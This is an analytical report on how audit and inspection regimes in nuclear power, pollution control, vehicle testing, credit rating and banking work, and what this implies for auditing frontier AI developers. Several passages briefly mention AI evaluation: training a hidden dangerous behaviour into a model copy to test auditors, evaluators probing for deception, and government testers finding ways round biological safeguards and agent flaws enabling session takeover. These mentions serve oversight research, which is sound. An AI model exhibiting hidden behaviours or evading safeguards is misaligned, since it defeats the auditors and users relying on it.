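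Some of the proxies are weak. The search for news about cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 43 million results, and the search about the power grid returned 50,000. The search engine probably handled the two phrases differently, since the public is unlikely to care 860 times as much about one as about the other. Counting pages of standards is also doubtful. Stein and colleagues reason that riskier industries need more standards and probably have more undiscovered risks. But aviation may have thousands of pages because investigators have spent decades finding out why aircraft crash, in which case the length of its standards reflects how much is known about its risks.

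Three of the 36 scores behind the criticality column also look wrong:

- Medical devices score high for harm. The accident that represents them is one with dangerous goods, which has little to do with medical devices and which the risk register gives a "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1–5%. Public disorder, which represents online platforms, has the same impact and likelihood and scores low.
- Radio devices score low for uncertainty, although their standards run to about 5,000 pages. Under the study's own rules, anything over 2,000 pages is at least medium.
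- Radio devices score high for sensitive information, and the reason given is the same as for aircraft, down to a mention of avionics. The main text calls this information less sensitive.

If the harm score for medical devices drops to low and the uncertainty score for radio devices rises to medium, the correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.71. If the sensitivity score for radio devices also drops to low, the correlation rises back to 0.86. The pattern is probably real, but changing two or three debatable scores can considerably alter its strength. The scores for market concentration are also debatable. Defence contractors score high, although the only index figure in their row is 176.

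The ranking of public involvement also depends on judgement. Aviation comes second because the FAA takes part in every step, but it had delegated 87% of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX by late 2016. Supporters of state inspection and of self-checking can both cite aviation in support, depending on whether they look at who has final authority or who does most of the work.

The most important limitation is that Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Governments may have learned by trial and error to put officials in charge of critical audits, or they may have done so because of a scandal, a powerful agency or an old connection with the military. Stein and colleagues accept that politics and history shape these regimes.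 For example, the NRC recently cut inspections after a presidential order, although a reactor accident could do as much harm as before. The study is therefore good evidence of what governments usually do, but much weaker evidence of what they should do about AI.

### Why it is hard to tell whether an audit regime works

Researchers cannot compare inspection regimes simply by counting disasters, because there are too few. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year under one regime, and half that chance under a better one. A country with 95 reactors would average 1.9 accidents over 20 years under the weaker regime and 0.95 under the better one. The chance of having no accident in that time would be 15% under the weaker regime and 39% under the better one. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence for the better regime, because that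 record is less than three times as likely under it.

The problem is worse for frontier AI. If six developers went ten years without a catastrophe, those 60 company-years would rule out only an annual risk above roughly 5% per company, at the usual 95% confidence. They would not rule out a 4% risk, which almost everyone would consider unacceptable.

Counting the faults that auditors find can mislead, although it seems more promising because these are much more common. An audit can raise the count by detecting faults and lower it by deterring companies from committing them. Suppose an inspectorate catches 80% of violations. Companies fear it and commit only 50 a year, of which it finds 40. A lax inspectorate that catches 20% might also find 40, because companies commit 200. The two would publish the same figure, although the first misses 10 violations and the second misses 160.

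Because of this ambiguity, the NRC's records could not show that the inspections it cut were unnecessary. Likewise, when the PCAOB finds fewer deficiencies in company audits, the audit firms may have improved or the PCAOB's inspectors may have become more lenient.

A third difficulty is that regulators inspect riskier companies more often. The NRC adds inspections at plants where it has found problems, so the most heavily inspected plants will usually have the worst records, even if every inspection helps. A researcher who compared plants in a single year might conclude that inspections cause problems. One who followed the worst plants over time could credit inspections with improvements that would have happened anyway, because some of those plants were only unlucky in the year that prompted the extra inspections.

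Reforms after a disaster raise the same problem for whole industries. Legislators tend to tighten the rules after an unusually bad year, and the following years will probably look better whether or not the new rules help.

### Evidence that gets round these problems

The most direct solution is to choose by lottery which companies an inspector visits, or who audits them. The riskier companies will then be spread fairly evenly between the groups, so a large difference that appears later is probably due to the audits. Such trials need an outcome common enough to count, such as workplace injuries or pollution. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, unless small and large failures have similar causes.

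Even without a lottery, the law sometimes divides companies in a way that is close to random. A new rule may apply to some companies and not to similar ones, or take effect in one region before another. The EU's rules for the largest platforms start at 45 million monthly users, and a platform with 46 million is probably much like one with 44 million. Researchers can compare companies on either side of such a line if there are enough of them and they did not choose their side. AI laws draw similar lines based on computing power and revenue, but too few developers are near them for the comparison to reveal much.

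Researchers can also check an audit's accuracy by having a second auditor, with no stake in the result, repeat the measurements, as certification bodies do when they retest a sample of approved radio devices. If the first auditor's figures are consistently more favourable, the first audit was flawed. Both auditors may still miss the same fault, particularly if they use the same method.

Planting a fault avoids that problem, because the person who planted it knows what the auditor should find. Mock attacks on American nuclear plants work this way, and they show how often the guards fail, which a count of real intrusions could not do. In AI, a research institute could train a dangerous hidden behaviour into a copy of a model and record which auditors find it. The result would depend on how closely the planted behaviour resembled a real one. Auditors who knew about the exercise might also work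 harder than usual, as Boeing may have done while it alternated weeks with the FAA's inspectors.

Investigations of scandals and accidents provide a different kind of evidence. Investigators with legal powers can read emails and question witnesses, and so discover why an audit failed. Without the House committee's investigation of the 737 MAX, the public might never have learned that some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA. But because hardly anyone investigates the scandals and accidents that audits prevented, these reports can show how a kind of audit fails but not how often.

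A lottery among six or so frontier AI developers would prove little, whatever the result. A regulator could get more evidence by randomly assigning accredited auditors to individual models and tests, and by giving some models to two auditors who do not see each other's results until both have reported.

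## Does it matter who picks and pays the auditor?

In most industries that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Critics think this corrupts the audit, because an auditor who reports too many faults can lose the client to a more lenient rival. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues see the same problem in the auditors who overlooked Enron's dubious accounting and in the rating agencies that gave top marks to bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

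Defenders of letting companies pick and pay their own auditors argue that auditors have a reputation to protect, since nobody would value a report from a firm known to be lenient. People who lose money because of a bad audit can sue, and the law can forbid the worst conflicts of interest, such as auditors selling consulting to companies they audit. If these pressures are strong enough, it should matter little who pays the auditor.

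Companies usually both choose and pay their auditors, but the two powers can be separated. For example, a regulator can appoint the auditor and have the company pay. Some of the evidence is mainly about who chooses the auditor, and some is mainly about who pays.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered many heavily polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants originally hired and paid the auditors, though the scheme had rules against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to audit.

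These rules achieved little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The economists and the board then tested a different system on the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put about half the plants under the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the rest continued as before. The new system had four parts:

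- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

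Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect their readings to be checked. The table shows the results for particulates (soot and dust) in smoke. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit, where a reading is legal but not suspiciously low.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
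|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Under the new system, the figure was about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come merely from the new system attracting more honest firms.

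About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped.

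Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

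The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent to reduce pollution. The economists tentatively value the benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to show whether auditors and the engineers who check them would eventually collude.

### Which parts of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the four parts as a package because there were too few plants to try each one separately. Only the bonus for accuracy started later. When it did, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence that repeat checks helped is weaker. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after one of their clients had received an unexpected check.

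Higher fees, repeat checks and assignment by the regulator also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If auditors were checked but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. If the regulator assigned auditors but set the fee too low, they could not afford to take the measurements.

When Gujarat adopted the reform, it left out the repeat checks of auditors' measurements, which were an important part. The pollution board's leaders approved assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed amount. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. But 3ie's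 *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that officials were only reading the reports and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. The officials gave no reason. 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

The bonus may still exist in another form. ATIRA, one of the auditors, says on its website that the board considers quality and integrity when deciding how many clients to give each auditor.

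Audit reports were still poor in some respects after assignment began. CAG's *Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter by India's national auditor, examined 26 reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the total amount of pollution a plant released, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings did not match those of the board's own inspectors or of continuous monitors. The board had not asked the auditors for the missing figures, and the state had cut the board's authorised staff from 728 to 505 in 2018. These findings don't show that auditors had gone back to inventing results, but they do show that assignment and fixed fees did not guarantee a thorough audit. It is also unclear whether these two measures alone reduced false reports by 80%, because the researchers measured that effect with all four parts in place.

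Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, held consultations on the scheme but did not adopt it. Neither had a system of private auditors to reform, and both continued to let plants certify themselves.

### Drivers who can choose their tester

Vehicle-emissions tests help to separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. Drivers pay for the test wherever they take the car, but they can look for a lenient tester only if there is more than one nearby.

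*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that meant about one more pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect did not appear at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. It was concentrated among older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages, which needed to attract customers, responded most strongly to competition.

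An earlier study by Thomas Hubbard (1998) found a somewhat larger effect in California, where having at least one close competitor raised the pass rate from 78.4% to 80.2%. State officials there failed cars more than twice as often as private garages did. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that as soon as a stricter limit took effect, more than half of the cars it should have put at risk of failing still passed. Few owners could have repaired their cars that quickly.

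Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, according to Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*. The Chilean government uses public tenders to decide how many companies may test cars in each area and what they can charge. About half of the areas have only one company. The economists followed more than 15 million tests of older cars and found that when the government let in a new competitor, pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly ten percentage points for the whole inspection and by about five for emissions alone. About 90% of cars had passed the emissions test before, so the failure rate on that test fell by about half.

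Most of this change came when an area went from one company to two, and further competitors made little difference. This could explain the small effects in New York and California, where most garages already had rivals. Local air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered, but traffic accidents did not measurably increase.

Vehicle emissions testing stations became more lenient at least six months before a new rival opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. This counts against the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest, which holds only if the people who choose the auditor want the truth. Most drivers want a certificate, and the neighbours who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station the drivers use.

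Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area to a single testing company, chosen by competitive tender. Alternatively, the government could assign drivers to stations and charge them to switch. Drivers would still pay for the test in both cases. The study's results suggest that taking away a client's choice of auditor can prevent much of the leniency, even if the client still pays.

### Who pays for factory audits

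Western brands often require audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. Sometimes the brand pays the auditor, and sometimes the supplier does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. According to a summary of the study, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when members of the audit team had visited the supplier before, or had less training or experience.

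This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned the payer at random. A brand might pay for the audit itself when it already distrusts a supplier, which would produce the same pattern. Auditors may also find fewer faults on a return visit because the factory has fixed the earlier ones. But we would expect both results if auditors go easier on clients who pay them or whom they know well.

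### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to buy these opinions, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid, partly because investors could easily copy a rating that someone else had bought. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, won a larger share of it. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. A new testing station in Chile had a similar effect.

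The conflict was more serious for securities built from bundles of home loans. A few investment banks supplied much of this business. They could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the one they chose. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Fees were not the only cause, because the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the country, and an honest analyst could have made that mistake. Still, Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that fees contributed. The first found that, at one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The second compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors,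 and found that their ratings differed most where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to let a board choose the agency for the first rating of each such security. The House bill had no such provision, and the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC, the securities regulator, to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up the system. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might take the government's choice of agency as an endorsement of the rating. Gujarat addressed the first objection by paying auditors for accuracy. That is harder with credit ratings, because it may take years to learn whether a rating was right.

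### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest audit firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the company. Enron went bankrupt that December.

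Andersen had far more to lose than Enron's $52 million in fees, which were less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, and it lost almost everything. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded documents, and by the end of 2002 it had practically ceased to exist. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. The threat of losing its reputation and being held liable did not prevent the bad audits. One likely reason is that the partners in Houston depended on Enron for their income and standing, while the risk fell on the whole firm.

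It is less clear how much the consulting mattered. The audit fee alone was large enough to make Andersen want to keep the client. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no evidence that auditors who earned more from consulting were less willing to warn that a client might fail. Other researchers have found signs that consulting weakens audits in other ways.

Congress nevertheless concentrated on consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an auditor from keeping a client's books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, among other services. The auditor can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years, and a member of the audit team must normally wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. Duflo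 and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change their audit firm periodically. Congress did not require it. The company's audit committee now appoints the auditor, but the company still pays.

### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns auditors from a pool | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The lottery may pick an unsuitable one; less competition on quality |
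| A levy on the industry pays for audits | Rewarding a lenient auditor with fees | Somebody has to set fair fees and share out the money |
| An insurer pays | Payment by a client that wants good news | The insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover |
| Fixed terms | Dismissing a strict auditor, or keeping a friendly one for decades | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |
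| A ban on consulting | Auditors checking their own advice or protecting other income | The company loses useful advice and the auditor loses revenue |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors going easy on a future employer | Fewer experts are available |

The first two remedies work best together. A company can still put pressure on an auditor assigned by a regulator if it negotiates the fee, and an auditor paid from a levy still has a reason to please the company if the company chose it. The other remedies are easier to introduce because they let the company keep choosing and paying its auditor. But Gujarat's original system already had limited terms and penalties for false reports, and its auditors still misreported on a large scale.

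### Few developers and few auditors

Philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money for outside assessments of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as other possible payers. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no single model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

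A levy would be cheap for the developers. If thorough, continuous audits cost $5 million a year for each of six developers, the total of $30 million would be about 0.03% of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone now take in each year.

A levy would not make auditors fully independent, however, because they also depend on developers for access to models and sometimes for the computing credits that testing requires. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers to see future models, which may tempt them to soften their findings even if they charge nothing. A law that moved the fees to a central fund would therefore also have to guarantee auditors' access and pay for their computing.

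Random assignment is harder in frontier AI because there are so few auditors. The Gujarat experiment could draw on a market of 42 audit firms in its first year. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards, had eight founding members, and not all of them test models for dangerous abilities. Those that do tend to specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, and Apollo Research mostly looks for deception by AI models. A lottery for the biological tests might have only one or two suitable entrants. A regulator could instead draw the lead auditor at random and let it hire the specialists, provided the developer cannot veto them.

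The Chilean proposal suggests another solution, in which auditors would compete for a single contract to audit every frontier developer for several years. No developer could then threaten to take its business elsewhere, and the auditor could compare all of them. But if the auditor's methods were poor, it would miss the same problems at every developer. A thief who broke into its systems could also reach several companies' secrets at once.

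Reputation may not be enough to prevent bad audits, even in a small market where everyone would quickly hear about one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation tends to work better where there are only a few large auditors, but think recent American experience shows that it is not enough without a regulator. Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of only five large firms. AI auditors would also find it harder to replace a client. An auditor that lost one of six developers would lose a sixth of its possible clients, whereas Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's revenue.

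Fixed terms would suit frontier AI if they were long enough. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs. At the recent pace of releases, an auditor appointed for three years would see about ten major models from the same developer. The regulator, not the developer, should decide whether to renew the appointment, because an auditor hoping for a second term will try to please whoever can grant it.

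Bans on consulting would shrink an already small pool of auditors. If a developer asked the best biosecurity specialists to help design its safeguards, a strict ban would prevent them from auditing the company at all. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing the safeguards they had worked on. Even that would go further than the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai criticises the accord for not defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest.

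Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for auditors who join a developer and for a developer's staff who become auditors. Many of the best candidates for new audit posts work at the developers, and a long ban on all audit work would exclude them just when auditors need to recruit. A rule against auditing a former employer would still let them audit other developers. They should first have to sell any shares in the company they left, though, because a harsh report on a rival could raise the value of those shares.

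## Can state inspectors keep up with the companies they inspect?

State inspectors do not need the goodwill of the companies they inspect, but critics doubt that they can keep up. Companies can pay specialists more than the government does and usually employ more of them. Inspectors who deal with the same managers for years may also adopt their point of view. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is the normal outcome, because a regulated industry has much more at stake than any single member of the public. Defenders of state inspection reply that it works when agencies have enough money and some protection from pressure.

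There are enough workplaces and banks for researchers to measure what inspectors achieve, but too few nuclear plants and aircraft makers.

### A lottery for workplace inspections

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' own records, because an inspection may prompt an employer to keep better records, which would make the workplace look more dangerous.

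The inspected workplaces had about 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the researchers had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or business survival. The study was large enough to detect a large effect on jobs, but it could have missed a small one.

The comparison probably understates what the inspectorate achieves, because the trial measured only the additional effect of a visit. Employers in the control group also knew an inspector could come, and some may have made their workplaces safer for that reason.

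Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes how the federal safety agency, OSHA, later used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect in a programme for those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again about 9%. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had better predicted where inspections would help most. A short-staffed agency can therefore gain a lot by choosing its targets well.

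These inspectors did not have to understand the business as well as its owners did. Many workplace hazards, such as a saw without a guard, are familiar and easy to see. The risks in a bank's loans are harder to judge, and the bank knows much more about them than the examiner does.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

An American bank can get its charter, the legal permission to operate, from a state or the federal government. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The two take turns examining the bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

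The examiners review a sample of loans, question the managers and score the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in danger of failing). They give an overall score and one for each of six areas: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The system is called CAMELS, after the areas' initials. The scores are confidential, but a bad one can lead to higher insurance premiums, more frequent examinations and formal orders to change.

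Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare the two. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) did this for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, using examinations from 1996 to 2010. Although both applied the same rules, federal examiners lowered a bank's score almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher ratios of capital to assets when federal examiners were in charge.

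Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks later failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received in the financial crisis. This suggests that the federal examiners' stricter scores were usually more accurate.

In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry and the characteristics of the staff could explain some of the state officials' leniency. In the published version, they attributed it mainly to the officials' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. They found no support for the "revolving door" idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Depositors and taxpayers still bear the risk when an official spares a bank to protect local employers, even though the motive isn't corrupt.

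Three of the same economists, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, also traced the careers of bank regulators. They reported in 2014 that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what one would expect if banks rewarded leniency. Banks may value people who know the rules well. But agencies have a different reason to worry, because more regulators left during booms and the better educated ones stayed for less time.

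### The effect of more supervision

The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and the supervisors in each concentrate on its largest banks. A bank can be among the five largest in one district while a bank of the same size ranks much lower in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, the top five banks in a district receive 15% to 50% more hours of supervision than similarly sized banks outside the top five.

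*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

The result could have gone the other way, because a bank that dominates its district might have used its influence to win more lenient treatment. The evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide, because the top banks in small districts may differ from their matches in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also looked at extra hours in an agency that already had trained examiners and strong legal powers, so a new agency without either might gain less from them.

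### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The Federal Reserve was Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the problems they did identify. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had rated its management satisfactory for years, and were still preparing to downgrade its rating for interest-rate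 risk when depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The review, led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also blamed his predecessors, who it said had lowered standards and encouraged a less assertive approach. Some staff described pressure to collect more evidence before they challenged a bank. Barr favoured stricter rules and had taken office only in 2022, so this conclusion suited him. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead of a 2018 law that eased the rules for mid-sized banks. Whoever is right about the policy, the supervisors had found serious problems that the bank had not fixed.

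Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. The FDIC said staff shortages had made it too slow to respond to problems there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023).

### Skill, staff and will

An agency can fail because its inspectors do not recognise a danger, because it has too few inspectors to look for it, or because they see the danger and do not act. All three can happen at once, as they probably did at Silicon Valley Bank, but each needs a different remedy.

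| What is missing | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Special pay scales | The agency still cannot match the best private offers |
| Skill | Experts borrowed from universities or firms | Many of them also work for the industry |
| Staff | A levy on the industry | The agency may come to depend on the companies that pay most |
| Will | Moving inspectors between companies every few years | New inspectors have to learn the company; no help if the pressure comes from above |
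| Will | Fixed responses to certain findings | Inspectors may avoid making a finding that triggers a response they think too harsh |

US bank regulators get most of their money from the industry or from their own operations, so they do not have to ask Congress for a budget each year. Since 1989 Congress has also let them set salaries outside the normal federal pay scale. Silicon Valley Bank still collapsed under the Fed's supervision. The Fed could afford good examiners, but a well-funded agency can still fail to confront a bank.

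A levy can even make an agency more lenient if companies can choose their regulator, which nuclear operators cannot do. Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the same agency in 2007 because it expected gentler regulation. In 2008 Washington Mutual collapsed and Countrywide had to sell itself, and Congress later abolished the agency.

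Rotation deals with inspectors who have grown too close to a company. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found staff reluctant to speak up and too deferential to banks. He thought the problem lay in the culture of the whole organisation, so moving staff to other banks would have helped only in part. Rotation also would not have helped the aviation engineers whose own managers sided with Boeing. In such cases an automatic response, like those in the NRC's action matrix, is more useful because it leaves managers less room to do nothing.

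### Two government institutes that test AI

Britain and the United States each have a small public body that tests frontier models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American body is part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body can license a model or fine a developer.

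| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No recent public figure |
| Leadership | Permanent director | Acting director |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Recent reports | Publishes research regularly | Stopped publishing its model assessments |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone takes in $10 million, the American centre's yearly budget, about every 80 minutes. A single investigation by METR used $400,000 of tokens, or 4% of that budget. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests can make a model's cyber abilities look weaker than they are,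 and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. Even so, 100 is near the bottom of the range of estimates of the technical staff a full audit regime would need, and the institute also does research.

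Neither government can match the developers' salaries. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top of the scale more than half was a special allowance added to normal civil service pay. Most US federal specialists cannot earn much more than $195,000. American developers often offered $300,000 or more for similar work, before any shares. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has attracted top technical staff despite its lower salaries.

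### What the institutes have found

DSIT said in its annual report for 2025–26 that the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A minister told Parliament in March that these tests had revealed many vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI said in September 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways to get round its safeguards against biological misuse. It also said the American centre had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

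The British institute also follows trends across developers, which no single company can easily do. The government's announcement of the institute's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute has since found that the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

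So the institutes are skilled enough to find flaws that developers had missed. The institutes may have missed others, but their findings are good evidence that governments can test frontier models.

### What they depend on companies for

The British institute has no legal right to see a model. Developers decide which models it can test, how early and with how much access. Some of its best work needed special help from developers. OpenAI, for instance, gave the institute non-public versions of its systems so that it could test their biological safeguards.

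In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

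The White House dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The interruption lasted 17 days. When testers get less than a week with a model before its release, they could miss it entirely during an interruption that long.

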